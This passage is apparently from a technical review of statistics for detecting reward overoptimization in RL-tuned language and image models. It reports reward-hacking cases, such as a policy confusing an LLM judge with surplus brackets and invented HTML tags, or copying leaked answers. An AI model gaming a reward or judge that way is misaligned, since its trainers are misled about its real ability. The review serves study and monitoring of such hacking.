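Two outputs within a distance $\delta$ of each other can differ in proxy reward by more than $K$ only if one of them lies farther than $r = (K/\delta - G)/\kappa$ from the mean. The probability of such a pair is at most $2P(\|Z\| > r)$. In one dimension, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, $\kappa = 1$, $D = 0.2$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $K = 0.05$, this probability is at most 1.4% if $\ell$ is 0.01 and at most 5.5% if $\ell$ is 0.02.

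Sharp pairs imply an error in the proxy if the true reward is smooth, changing by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Ackermann and colleagues measure the error with the Bradley–Terry loss, the standard loss for training a reward model on preference pairs. The proxy's loss exceeds that of the true reward by at least

$$2\left(\mathrm{logistic}(K) - \mathrm{logistic}(L\delta)\right)^2 P(\text{sharp pair})$$

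If 10% of pairs are near-identical answers that differ by at most 0.1 in true reward but by more than 2 in proxy reward, the excess loss is at least 0.025 nats. Random guessing gives a total loss of 0.69 nats.

### Assumptions and a blind spot

The proof assumes a normally distributed policy with fixed noise, a smooth proxy, a smooth true reward, and continuous outputs with a meaningful distance between them. Image generators fit these assumptions better than language models, which write discrete tokens. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance between hidden states instead, so that answers with similar meanings count as close. Even with this measure, changing one digit can make a correct mathematical answer wrong. A perfectly accurate checker then scores two similar answers very differently, and the gradient can be large without any reward error.

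The paper also makes a slip in linking parameters to outputs. It gives only an upper limit for the radius $D$, based on the direction in which a parameter change moves the output most, but a guarantee in every direction requires a lower limit, based on the direction in which the change moves the output least. This can be fixed, but the fix weakens the result for a policy whose outputs respond very unevenly to its parameters.

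The blind spot matters more for an alarm. Flatness limits the number of sharp pairs, but sharp pairs only set a minimum for the error, so a flat region can still have a large error of another kind. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that they do not show whether their method avoids flat but incorrect regions. CHERRL's planted bonus illustrates such a region. Once every answer contains the rewarded self-praise, the proxy is wrong by the same 0.5 on all of them, so the bonus creates no reward differences between answers. If a share $q$ of answers contains the self-praise, the probability that exactly one answer in a random pair contains it is $2q(1-q)$, which is 18% at $q = 0.1$, 50% at $q = 0.5$ and zero at $q = 1$.

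An older theorem also predicts that a fully learned exploit looks quiet. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that the expected gradient for one prompt satisfies

$$\|\nabla V(x)\| \le 6\,T\,\gamma\,\mathrm{SD}(r)^{2/3}$$

Here $V(x)$ is the expected reward on prompt $x$, $T$ is the length of the answer, $\gamma$ measures how strongly the parameters affect the logits, and $\mathrm{SD}(r)$ is the standard deviation of the reward across the policy's answers. If half the answers use an exploit that earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the standard deviation is 0.5. When 99% of answers use the exploit, the standard deviation is 0.1 and the upper limit on the gradient is about two-thirds lower. A policy that solves the task without an exploit in 99% of attempts has the same limit. An alarm based on the gradient norm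 would therefore have to detect an exploit while it was still spreading.

### The norm in training runs

Ackermann and colleagues tested the link by training Pythia 1B, a small open model, to summarize Reddit posts, with a larger reward model as the gold standard. They replaced the reference model with the current policy, usually every 200 steps. At successive checkpoints, they measured the Bradley–Terry loss on the policy's own answers and estimated sharpness as the largest drop in reward among 32 random changes to the parameters.

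After each reset, the gradient norm spiked while the reward rose quickly. Once the reward leveled off, the norm, sharpness and Bradley–Terry loss all fell. The paper describes the norm and reward accuracy as correlated, but the evidence is a plot of this one run, smoothed over 30 steps, with no correlation coefficient. Any quantity that settles after a reset would appear correlated with the norm in such a plot.

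The spikes would also cause false alarms. Pythia 1B policies trained with resets beat the reference summaries in 78.1% of comparisons, compared with 62.2% for policies trained with a fixed reference model, yet an alarm on rising gradient norms would have fired after every reset.

A comparison between runs gives better support. In the team's training runs with Qwen2.5-0.5B, stronger penalties on the gradient norm led to a lower Bradley–Terry loss on 4,096 pairs of the policy's answers. The strongest penalty brought the loss below its starting value, which neither a KL penalty nor resets did.

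The run closest to an alarm's intended use trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the judge. The judge had the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. Without a penalty, the policy learned to confuse the judge by adding surplus brackets and invented HTML tags. The judge's scores rose sharply, while test accuracy peaked early and then collapsed to 2%, below the 3% the model scored before training.

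The gradient norm rose when the hacking began, at the same time as true reward fell rather than before. An alarm on the norm could still have caught the hacking sooner than infrequent evaluations would, but the paper doesn't give a threshold or say how many steps sooner. The judge's score jumped at about the same time, so an alarm on sudden gains in proxy reward might have worked as well. Another simple alternative is to monitor the spread of rewards among answers to the same prompt, since Razin's theorem ties the gradient to this spread and trainers can log it directly.

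### Penalizing the gradient norm

Gradient regularization adds a penalty on the squared norm to the training objective. To estimate its effect, the trainer computes the gradient, moves the parameters a tiny distance $\varepsilon$ along it, and computes the gradient again:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\nabla\|g(\phi)\|^2 \approx \frac{g(\phi + \varepsilon\, g(\phi)) - g(\phi)}{\varepsilon}$$

In one set of mathematics runs, this raised the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds. Generating the answers took 7.4 seconds, so the whole step took only about 1% longer.

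The table gives win rates against reference answers for AlpacaFarm and test accuracy for GSM8K, all in percent. The policies are Qwen2.5 models.

| Task and policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| AlpacaFarm, 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
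| GSM8K with rule-based reward, 0.5B | 3.0 | 46.7 | 44.3 | 50.9 |
| GSM8K with rule-based reward, 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| GSM8K with judge, 0.5B | 3.0 | 2.0 | 26.4 | 42.8 |
| GSM8K with judge, 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The gains are largest where the reward is easiest to exploit, as the theory predicts. The comparison with the KL penalty on GSM8K is less reliable, because the researchers used a higher learning rate with the gradient penalty and did not tune the strength of either penalty, whereas they tuned both on AlpacaFarm.

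An outside test of gradient regularization was less favorable. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems whose prompts contained the correct answer in disguised form. They measured true reward on prompts without the leaked answer. With no safeguard, true reward peaked at 0.505, then fell to 0.19 after one pass through the data and to zero after two. With gradient regularization, it peaked at 0.509 and was 0.39 after one pass, but also fell to zero after two.

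The penalty delayed the hacking but did not prevent it. One possible reason is that copying a leaked answer works on every prompt and keeps working after small changes to the parameters, which would make it a flat but wrong maximum. A stronger penalty might also have delayed the hacking for longer, but the paper does not give the strength it used.

Together, these experiments are decent evidence that the gradient norm is related to some kinds of overoptimization. Like the experiments with the energy loss penalty, they provide little evidence about how early the norm changes before overoptimization begins.

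### Length and direction of individual gradients

A batch gradient averages the contributions of many answers. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, instead took each answer separately and computed the gradient of its log-probability with respect to small adapters added to five layers. This gradient is only part of the policy gradient because it leaves out the advantage.

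On mathematics problems with leaked answers, the gradient norm hardly differed between hacked and honest answers. It averaged 0.23 for hacked answers and 0.24 for honest ones at step 5, and 0.27 and 0.22 at step 10, with standard deviations of about 0.1. On logic questions, where hacking meant choosing the right option with faulty reasoning, the norm at step 5 averaged 0.33 for hacked answers and 0.25 for honest ones, but the hacked answers had a standard deviation of 0.45.

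The gradient directions were more informative. Wang and colleagues scaled every gradient to the same length, compressed it to 1,024 numbers and sorted the answers into two clusters. A language model then inspected 16 answers from each cluster to decide which cluster contained the hacks. On the mathematics problems, the F1 score was 0.77 at step 5 and 0.76 at step 10, compared with 0.65 and 0.66 for clusters of hidden states. By step 20, when over 90% of answers were hacks, the F1 score had dropped to 0.16 because the clustering method tends to divide answers into groups of similar size.

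The researchers call this early detection, and it did precede the takeover at step 20. But even the cluster with fewer hacks contained about 20% hacks at step 5, so at least that share of the labeled answers were already hacks. By EleutherAI's 10% rule, the onset had passed. The method is also slow, with a reported runtime of 2.8 minutes per answer. At that rate, a batch of 256 answers would take about 12 hours.

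### Directional drift of the weights

Deng and colleagues measured direction in the accumulated change to the model's weights. If $W_0$ is a weight matrix at the start and $W_t$ the same matrix at step $t$, a singular value decomposition writes the change as

$$W_t - W_0 = \sum_i s_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$$

The more the layer's input resembles the pattern $v_i$, the more of the direction $u_i$ each term adds to the output, with strength $s_i$. The statistic is the cosine similarity between the strongest output direction, $u_1$, at one step and the same direction at another. Directional drift is a fall in this similarity.

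The idea builds on *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, in which Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that the leading term of the weight change, scaled up to the size of the full change, recovers about 99% of the gains in reasoning. They also report that this term moves along a nearly straight path during training. Their forecasts are better evidence for this than their regressions, because a close fit is easy to get with thousands of entries per vector and few checkpoints. For one model, extrapolating the path from the first 40% of training gave an average score of 53.3 on six benchmarks, the same as the fully trained model and 7 points above the 40% checkpoint.

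If healthy training follows a predictable path, a departure from it could be a warning. Deng and colleagues compared steps 20 and 80 in a clean run and a hacked one. The average cosine similarity across layers was around 0.8 (about 37 degrees) in the clean run and roughly 0.2 lower (about 53 degrees) in the hacked run, for nearly every type of weight matrix. In the layers that drifted most, the hacked run's similarity sometimes fell below 0.1.

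The comparison ends at step 80, which is too late to provide evidence of early warning, because the proxy reward saturated near 0.9 within about 50 steps without a safeguard. Comparisons at steps 30, 40 and 50 might show an earlier departure, but the paper does not include them. It also compares only one run of each kind, so the agreement across many matrices adds little, since they all come from the same two runs.

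A delay is also likely because the decomposition ranks terms by strength. Suppose useful learning has built up a leading term of strength 20, and an exploit adds a separate term, with its own input pattern and output direction, that grows by 1 per step. The leading direction stays the same for 20 steps, then switches completely. If the useful term has reached 100, the switch takes 100 steps. Measuring the change over only the last 10 or 20 steps would reveal the exploit sooner, but with more noise.

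The same switch can happen in a healthy run whenever the two strongest terms are nearly equal. Cai and colleagues found modules whose paths were irregular and often changed direction, and paths were generally less regular in the attention layers. Comparing the top five directions as a group avoids false alarms when only their order changes. Deng and colleagues also made this comparison, and the gap between the two runs remained.

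Their intervention is stronger evidence that direction matters. They trained briefly on clean examples, then restricted updates to the leading output directions from that phase. With ten directions, true reward peaked at 0.541 and was still 0.510 after two passes through the data. The peak was higher than in ordinary training, so the restriction did not work simply by stopping the model from learning.

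However, the leading direction may not be the best one to watch. In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on arithmetic puzzles and, every ten steps, kept only the rescaled leading term of the weight update. Training reward was clearly lower than in ordinary training, but test accuracy was almost the same, so the weaker terms had raised the reward without improving test results. A monitor of $u_1$ does not measure these terms. They are not all harmful, since removing them from finished models usually lowered scores on general knowledge and safety.

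### The cost of the decomposition

A full decomposition of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix takes at least several thousand multiplications per parameter. A monitor that uses only $u_1$ can compute it by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a trial vector by the matrix and its transpose. Each round takes two multiplications per parameter, and training takes about three per parameter for each token, so 50 rounds take about as much arithmetic as training on 33 tokens. Few rounds are necessary if the leading term is much stronger than the next, and Ye and colleagues found that it usually stands out, even though it accounts for little of the total change.

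Measuring drift every ten steps should add little computation, but it requires more memory and takes more work to set up than the gradient norm. The monitor needs the original weights, which take up 14 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model at two bytes per number. A run with a KL penalty already keeps them as the reference model, unless it resets that model. Large training systems also split each matrix across several processors, so the monitor has to gather the pieces or coordinate the multiplication.

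### Other causes of a gradient spike

The gradient norm can jump for reasons unrelated to overoptimization, including an approaching training collapse. Several of these causes have simple checks.

| Cause | Usual pattern | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate too high | Repeated spikes while the reward swings up and down | Resume from an earlier checkpoint at half the rate |
| Unusual batch | One isolated spike | Run the same prompts through the previous checkpoint |
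| Clipping | Norm stuck at a fixed ceiling | Log the norm before clipping |
| Numerical error | Erratic or infinite values | Recompute the same batch at higher precision |
| Reference reset | Spike right after each reset | Compare with earlier resets |

Batches deserve the most attention because they change at every step. The theorem of Razin and colleagues allows larger gradients for prompts with longer answers or more varied rewards. When sampling noise dominates, quadrupling the batch size halves the gradient norm.

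The training algorithm also affects the scale of the gradient norm. Ackermann and colleagues used a version of GRPO that does not divide advantages by their standard deviation, so the norm directly reflects the spread of rewards. Standard GRPO does divide by it, which removes much of that effect, so a threshold set for one version would not suit the other.

Clipping takes two forms. Many trainers cap the norm of the whole gradient, and Ackermann and colleagues capped it at 1. If the log records the norm after the cap, an alarm set above 1 can never go off. PPO's clipping rule drops individual tokens from the gradient once their probability has moved too far. This has no effect on the first update from a fresh batch but a greater effect on later ones, so a monitor should compare first updates only with other first updates.

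A developer can check whether a large gradient norm comes from the model or the data by running an older checkpoint on the new prompts and the new checkpoint on older prompts. The batch is responsible if the older checkpoint also produces a large norm, and the model has changed if the new checkpoint produces one on the older prompts. The test requires fresh answers from each checkpoint, so it makes sense only after an alarm. It also can't distinguish an exploit from a new skill, because both make some answers score far better than others while they spread. Someone has to read the answers that earned the most reward to tell which it is.

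## Reward-tuned diffusion models

Developers also use rewards to tune image generators, most of which are diffusion models. Images fit the continuity assumption behind gradient regularization better than text does. Some of the statistics used for language models can also be computed for diffusion models, but a few of them behave quite differently.

### Tuning an image generator on a reward

A diffusion model starts with pure random noise and removes a little of it at a time, often over 20 to 50 steps. At each step, a network takes the noisy image $x_t$ and the text prompt $c$ and predicts the mean of a slightly cleaner version. A sampler then adds a small amount of fresh noise:

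$$p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c) = \mathcal{N}\left(\mu_\theta(x_t,t,c),\ \sigma_t^2 I\right)$$

Tuning changes the mean $\mu_\theta$, while a fixed schedule sets the noise level $\sigma_t$. Stable Diffusion, the open model used in most of these experiments, works on a compressed version of the image and decodes it at the end.

Denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO) treats every denoising step as an action, much as PPO treats every token. The model generates a complete image, the reward model scores it, and the update makes the steps behind high-scoring images more probable. The reward can be any number, such as a count of correctly drawn objects. DRaFT and AlignProp instead differentiate the reward, computing how the score would change with each pixel and carrying that gradient back through the denoising steps to the model's parameters. This requires a differentiable reward and a lot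 of memory, so developers often carry the gradient back through only the last few steps.

*ReDiF* (Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee, 2025) argues that differentiating through the reward model is more prone to exploiting the reward than using policy gradients, because it follows the reward model's gradient exactly, even where the gradient points away from better images. Policy gradients follow it only on average, with sampling noise. In the paper's experiment, both methods trained a fast generator to reproduce a slow one's images, using the same reward. The policy-gradient version scored 18.8 on FID, a distance between generated and real images (lower is better), and the differentiation version scored 21.7. But the differentiation version also used a noise-free sampler and a shortened backward pass, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of following the gradient exactly.

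### What overoptimized images look like

In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tuned Stable Diffusion on a score for visual appeal, using 45 animal names as prompts. They compared methods at the same score, about 7. Images from the models tuned with DDPO and AlignProp had converged on similar styles, backgrounds and sunlight. On new prompts, such as one for four wolves in a park, those models also matched the requested colors, numbers and places less well than the model tuned with the researchers' own method.

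Other rewards cause different visible flaws. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) describes simplified scenes with missing backgrounds after training on GenEval, an automatic test of whether the requested objects appear in the right number, color and position. *Do Less, Achieve More* (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) mentions high contrast and sharp but distorted details. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found unrealistic images full of artifacts under a wide range of rewards.

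He, Ye and colleagues (2025) give figures for this in *GARDO*. They tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium using GRPO without a KL penalty, once with a reward for accurately writing requested text and once with GenEval as the reward. PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv3 are reward models trained on people's choices between images, and CLIPScore measures how well an image matches its prompt.

| Measure | Before tuning | Tuned on text accuracy (600 steps) | Tuned on GenEval (2,000 steps) |
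|---|---|---|---|
| Text accuracy | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| GenEval | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.07 | 4.67 | 4.80 |
| PickScore | 22.40 | 21.82 | 21.92 |
| ImageReward | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| HPSv3 | 9.70 | 8.11 | 6.73 |
| CLIPScore | 28.2 | 27.9 | 28.4 |
| Diversity | 21.84 | 18.15 | 15.6 |

The pattern matches the gold-model experiments on text, except that the metrics moved in different directions. In the GenEval run, CLIPScore and text accuracy rose slightly while the preference-model and aesthetic scores fell, so a developer who checked only CLIPScore would have missed the decline.

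### Entropy that never moves

The entropy of one denoising step, for an image of $k$ numbers, is

$$H_t = \frac{k}{2}\log\left(2\pi e\,\sigma_t^2\right)$$

Each step's entropy does not depend on the mean $\mu_\theta$, so neither it nor the total over all steps changes with what the model learns. Entropy therefore cannot give warning of overoptimization in these models. The developer sets it, and *E-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) raises it by merging several sampler steps into one.

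Finished images can become more alike even when the entropy of each step stays the same. A simple example is an "image" that is a single number, made in one step that adds noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ to a predicted mean. The starting noise has a standard deviation of 1. If the predicted mean equals the starting noise, the results have a standard deviation of 1.005. If training makes the predicted mean zero for every start, the standard deviation falls to 0.1. The step's entropy is −0.88 nats in both cases (the entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative), so only a comparison of finished images reveals the collapse. Token entropy is more useful here because it falls when a language model settles on a stock phrase.

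### KL divergence as a squared shift

The KL divergence does carry over. Because the policy and the reference model share the same variance, each step contributes

$$D_t = \frac{\|\mu_\theta - \mu_{\text{ref}}\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}$$

and the total for a path is the sum over its steps, averaged over paths that the policy generates. The likelihood ratio that PPO and GRPO clip also depends only on two means, as *NormGuard* (2026) points out, so a trainer can log the share of clipped steps as it would for text.

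The values in nats are hard to compare with those for text. The compressed image in Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16,384 numbers. If tuning shifts each of them by 1% of $\sigma_t$, the divergence is 0.8 nats per step and 41 nats over 50 steps. A shift of 10% gives about 4,100 nats over the same 50 steps.

The divergence depends on the sampler as well as the model. For the same shift, halving $\sigma_t$ quadruples the divergence. Many recent generators, called flow models, add no noise by default, so their steps are deterministic and the divergence is undefined until a developer adds noise. In the formula that *CrystalGRPO* (2026) gives for the divergence with added noise, lowering the noise setting from 0.7 to 0.35 multiplies the divergence by 2.9 for the same change in the network's prediction. Very fast generators can have a similar problem. Jia, Nan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Fine-Tuning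 Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward*, note that the second step of a two-step model is deterministic, which leaves only the first step to measure. In all these cases, a developer could log the squared shift, though its scale would still depend on the model.

As with text, computing the divergence requires an extra pass through the reference model. Many developers train only a small adapter on top of frozen weights, so they can run that pass by switching the adapter off, without storing a second model.

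It is less clear what we can infer about overoptimization from the divergence. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* reports that a KL penalty mainly changes the pace of tuning, since runs with and without it showed similar hacking once they reached similar rewards. Gao and colleagues found the same for language models. However, the image finding comes from looking at samples, and other results disagree with it. In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tuned two versions of Stable Diffusion on two rewards. In three of the four settings, the run with a KL penalty ended with both a higher reward and more varied images than the run without one. If the penalty had only changed the pace, the run with the higher reward would have had less varied images.

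*iADD* (2026) uses a better design for such questions, comparing methods by their diversity at a fixed reward and their reward at a fixed diversity. Its KL-penalized variant resisted hacking better than an unpenalized one but did not match the paper's proposed method.

Distance from the reference model is also a poor sign of harm, because a model has to move away from the reference to learn useful skills. He et al. trained models to draw one to nine objects, then tested them on ten. The original model succeeded 1% of the time, compared with 9% for a model trained with a strong KL penalty and 28% for one trained with no penalty. In their own method, when the KL divergence passes a threshold, the trainer replaces the reference model with the current policy so that learning can continue, rather than treating the divergence as a warning.

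### Diversity

Since entropy is fixed, a developer who wants to detect collapse has to measure diversity directly. This usually means generating several images for one prompt, passing them through a pretrained image network, and averaging the distances between the outputs. GRPO already generates a group of images for every prompt (24 in He and colleagues' experiments), so the only extra work is the pass through the image network. DRaFT and AlignProp runs may need additional samples.

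Image diversity falls a great deal during reward tuning. When Liu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on PickScore with GRPO, the normalized reward rose from 0.27 to 0.59 and one measure of diversity fell from 0.75 to 0.38. The Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct images in a set, fell from 79 to 37.

The trouble is that even a perfect reward would have this effect. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best possible policy is

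$$\pi^*(x\mid c) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\,e^{r(x,c)/\beta}$$

Suppose two kinds of image are equally common at first and score 1.0 and 0.9. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy produces the higher-scoring kind 2.7 times as often as the other. With $\beta = 0.01$, it does so 22,000 times as often, and the other kind practically disappears, although its score is only slightly lower. Liu and colleagues conclude that loss of diversity is inherent in maximizing a reward and not only a result of flaws in it. They also found that the range of images shrank steadily throughout a GRPO run, with no turning point that could mark the onset of overoptimization.

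The figures from *GARDO* are more encouraging because they come from several differently trained models. Ranking the six text-accuracy results by diversity gives almost the same order as ranking them by HPSv3, which none of the runs trained on. The rank correlation is 0.94 for these results and 0.90 for the five GenEval results. The runs with an ordinary KL penalty are also close to being healthy controls, which most of the language experiments lack. The KL-penalized run tuned on text raised accuracy from 0.58 to 0.86, while HPSv3 rose slightly, from 9.70 to 9.89, and diversity barely fell, from 21.84 to 21.32.

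These results come from single runs, measured at the end of training, and the penalty itself keeps images close to the varied output of the original model. Some of the other runs rewarded diversity directly. A limit on how far diversity may fall would also be hard to reuse across rewards. With a KL penalty, diversity on Liu and colleagues' measure fell by 44% in the PickScore run and by 2% in the text run.

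### Scoring with other reward models

Image researchers rarely have a gold reward model, so they score images with reward models they did not train on. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* used this method systematically and called it cross-reward generalization. It trained on the aesthetic score and evaluated with ImageReward, trained on HPSv2 (an earlier relative of HPSv3) and evaluated with PickScore, and did the reverse. Plotting one score against the other shows how much the second score changes as the proxy improves.

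Some studies of reward-tuned diffusion models treat either a fall or a slow rise in a second reward model's score as a sign of overoptimization. The slow rise is doubtful evidence, since a widening gap between the two scores need not mean harm. Scores that share a weakness can also rise together despite overoptimization, and several of these reward models were trained on similar data, people's choices between generated images.

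Before the 2024 paper by Zhang and colleagues, DDPO and AlignProp relied on someone looking at samples during training and stopping the run when the images began to deteriorate. Zhang and colleagues objected that this does not scale. It is still a reasonable safeguard for a single run, since a person can judge a page of images in seconds, though judging as many long answers takes far longer.

He and colleagues turned disagreement between reward models into a number for each image. If $w(x)$ is the share of the batch that image $x$ beats under a given model, their uncertainty score is

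$$U(x) = w_{\text{proxy}}(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[w_1(x) + w_2(x)\right]$$

with the aesthetic score and ImageReward as the two auxiliary models. An image that beats 90% of the batch on the proxy but only 30% and 50% on the others scores 0.5. The trainer applies a KL penalty to only the most uncertain images, about 10% of them. Together with the resets of the reference model, this gave a text accuracy of 0.91 after 600 steps and an HPSv3 score of 9.22. The unpenalized run with the same accuracy to within two points scored 8.11. The images that the method picked out had high proxy rewards and very low scores on rewards outside training, so the disagreement does identify bad samples.

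The batch average of $U$ would not work as an alarm. Without ties, the average win rate in a batch is the same under every reward model, so the average of $U$ is always zero. Ranks within a batch also cannot show a decline that affects every image equally. The spread of $U$, or the share of images with $U$ above a fixed level, avoids the first problem. The auxiliary models' average scores avoid both, and the trainer has already computed them.

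### Dormant neurons in the critic

The 2024 study also looked for a warning sign inside the training system. Its method uses a critic, a small network that estimates the reward from noisy intermediate images. The researchers divided each neuron's average activation by the average for its layer or module. They called a neuron dormant if the result was at or below a threshold, set to zero in the main tests. The share of dormant neurons in the critic rose slowly during training.

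Earlier work on reinforcement learning treated dormant neurons as lost capacity and recommended resetting them. In this study, periodically resetting them made overoptimization worse. Resetting every neuron also made it worse, but by less. Resetting only the active neurons reduced it, more than a KL penalty did. The researchers suggest that active neurons retain the critic's overfitting to its first images, while dormant ones limit overoptimization.

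These experiments are evidence against using the share of dormant neurons as an early warning. Within a run, the share rose as training continued and overoptimization became more likely. Across runs, resetting dormant neurons lowered the share at every step but made overoptimization worse, while resetting active neurons reduced overoptimization without lowering the share, so a high share could accompany either outcome. The statistic also requires a critic, which GRPO, DRaFT and AlignProp do not have. The researchers found very few dormant neurons in the image model itself, where only the adapter's neurons could be reset.

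### Reward sharpness

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, propose a statistic that takes advantage of the continuity of images. Reward sharpness is the largest drop in the proxy reward that a small change to an image can cause, averaged over images:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x) - \min_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho} r(x+\epsilon)\right]$$

Finding the worst change exactly would take a search, so they take a single step of length $\rho$ against the gradient:

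$$S \approx \mathbb{E}\left[r(x) - r\left(x - \rho\,\frac{\nabla_x r(x)}{\|\nabla_x r(x)\|}\right)\right]$$

For a small $\rho$, the sharpness is nearly $\rho$ times the length of the reward's gradient with respect to the image. A gradient of length 3 and a $\rho$ of 0.01 give a sharpness of about 0.03. DRaFT and AlignProp already compute this gradient, so logging its length adds almost no computation, and the one-step value takes one more pass through the reward model. A policy-gradient run would need an extra backward pass to compute it. A reward that counts objects or checks spelling may have no useful gradient.

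The reasoning comes from adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small to see but enough to make a classifier give the wrong label. Where the reward is steep, the generator can raise its score through similar changes without making a better picture. This applies the flatness argument for language models to the image as well as to the parameters.

Kim and Sim tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with DRaFT-K, which differentiates through only the last $K$ denoising steps. They tracked sharpness, PickScore and ImageReward. Higher sharpness was correlated with lower scores (−0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward).

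Kim and Sim acknowledge that PickScore and ImageReward are only proxies for human judgment. They also ran a study in which 17 people compared images from finished models, but they consider it too small for firm conclusions. They chose the single step over a longer search because it gave the best correlation, so the figures are somewhat inflated.

A correlation across a run's checkpoints doesn't test lead time, because shuffling the checkpoints would leave it unchanged. It therefore can't show which quantity moved first. Two unrelated quantities can also be strongly correlated just because both drift steadily during the run. If they drift in opposite directions, and the drift accounts for 80% of the variance in each, their correlation will be about −0.8.

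The training experiments are stronger evidence that sharpness matters. Kim and Sim replaced the reward with its lowest value under small changes to both the image and the model's parameters. On one set of prompts, plain AlignProp raised HPSv2 from 23.6 to 24.9 while PickScore fell from 20.6 to 20.2. With the flattened reward, HPSv2 rose to 32.0 and PickScore to 21.5. The method did not simply slow training, since HPSv2, the proxy, rose much further than with plain AlignProp.

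In the same comparison, ReFL and DRTune, which also differentiate the reward, are good candidates for healthy controls. They raised HPSv2 to about 35 without flattening, and PickScore rose to about 22. Sharpness curves from those runs would test whether a rise in sharpness is specific to the harm. If sharpness climbed there too, it would be tracking the proxy reward instead.

A threshold would also need recalibrating for each reward model, because sharpness depends on the reward's scale. Multiplying a reward by ten multiplies its sharpness by ten, but doesn't change training that normalizes the reward.

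### The training reward as a stopping signal

*ReDiF* explains why it doesn't work to stop fine-tuning when the proxy reward levels off. Its reward measures how similar the fast generator's image is to the slow generator's, as judged by pretrained image encoders. An encoder reduces an image to far fewer numbers, so it cannot detect most of the ways an image can change. A color image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values, so an encoder with 1,000 outputs misses small changes in at least 785,432 independent directions. Four such encoders together still miss more than 99% of the directions.

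Once the image matches in the directions that the encoders register, further training can keep the reward steady or raise it while the image drifts in directions they don't register. In 20-epoch runs, the similarity rewards peaked between epochs 12 and 17, then stayed high or kept rising without further gains in quality. In one run extended to 50 epochs, the image stayed stable for a few epochs past the planned end but showed structured artifacts by epoch 35. The researchers therefore used FID on a small held-out set to decide how long to train.

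Tighkhorshid and colleagues also found that the timing depended on image size. The same rewards stayed useful for longer on 64-by-64-pixel images, which give the policy a smaller space to search. A stopping epoch chosen on small images would come too late for large ones.

This failure is almost the opposite of the one Kim and Sim describe, in which the generator exploits directions where the reward is very steep. In *ReDiF*, the damage lies in directions where the reward is flat, so sharpness cannot detect it. The KL divergence could, because it reflects any shift in the predicted mean, but it would respond equally to harmless changes. A developer would need to know which kind of failure to expect before choosing between the two statistics.

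Yan and colleagues use a leveling reward as a stopping rule within the generation of a single image. They estimate the finished picture at each denoising step and stop applying updates to later steps once the reward gain has flattened, because training on those steps tends to overfit fine detail. The rule determines which denoising steps to train, not when the whole run should end. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) similarly attributes repetitive structures and exaggerated local patterns to repeated use of one reward across denoising steps.

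### How the image evidence compares with the language evidence

In both fields, the strongest evidence comes from changing the training objective, which does not show that a statistic changes early. The image experiments do not measure lead time or false-alarm rates across repeated runs either.

The main practical difference from text models is that a direct check takes little extra compute. Scoring a training image with a second reward model takes one pass through that model, while generating the image takes dozens of passes through the generator. He et al. describe the overhead of their two auxiliary models as negligible. A developer can therefore plot several outside scores at every training step, whereas strong evaluations of long text answers may be available only every few hundred steps. An internal statistic for images would be useful only if it gave warning before those outside scores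 started to fall, or caught a flaw that all the available reward models share.

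## False alarms, base rates and what an alarm should trigger

Even a statistic that reacts early will give mostly false alarms if overoptimization is rare. Suppose a developer does 1,000 fine-tuning runs of 500 steps each, 5% of them overoptimize, and the CUSUM chart from the worked example detects 80% of those. With a threshold of 5, the chart gives a false alarm in about 40% of healthy runs, so it would go off in 40 overoptimizing runs and 380 healthy ones. Only about 9.5% of its alarms would be true. Raising the threshold to about 7.3 cuts the false-alarm rate to 5%. If the chart still detected 80% of the overoptimizing runs, about 46% of its alarms would be true.

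The general formula, with $b$ for the share of runs that overoptimize (the base rate), is

$$\text{odds that an alarm is true} = \frac{b}{1-b}\times\frac{\text{catch rate}}{\text{false-alarm rate}}$$

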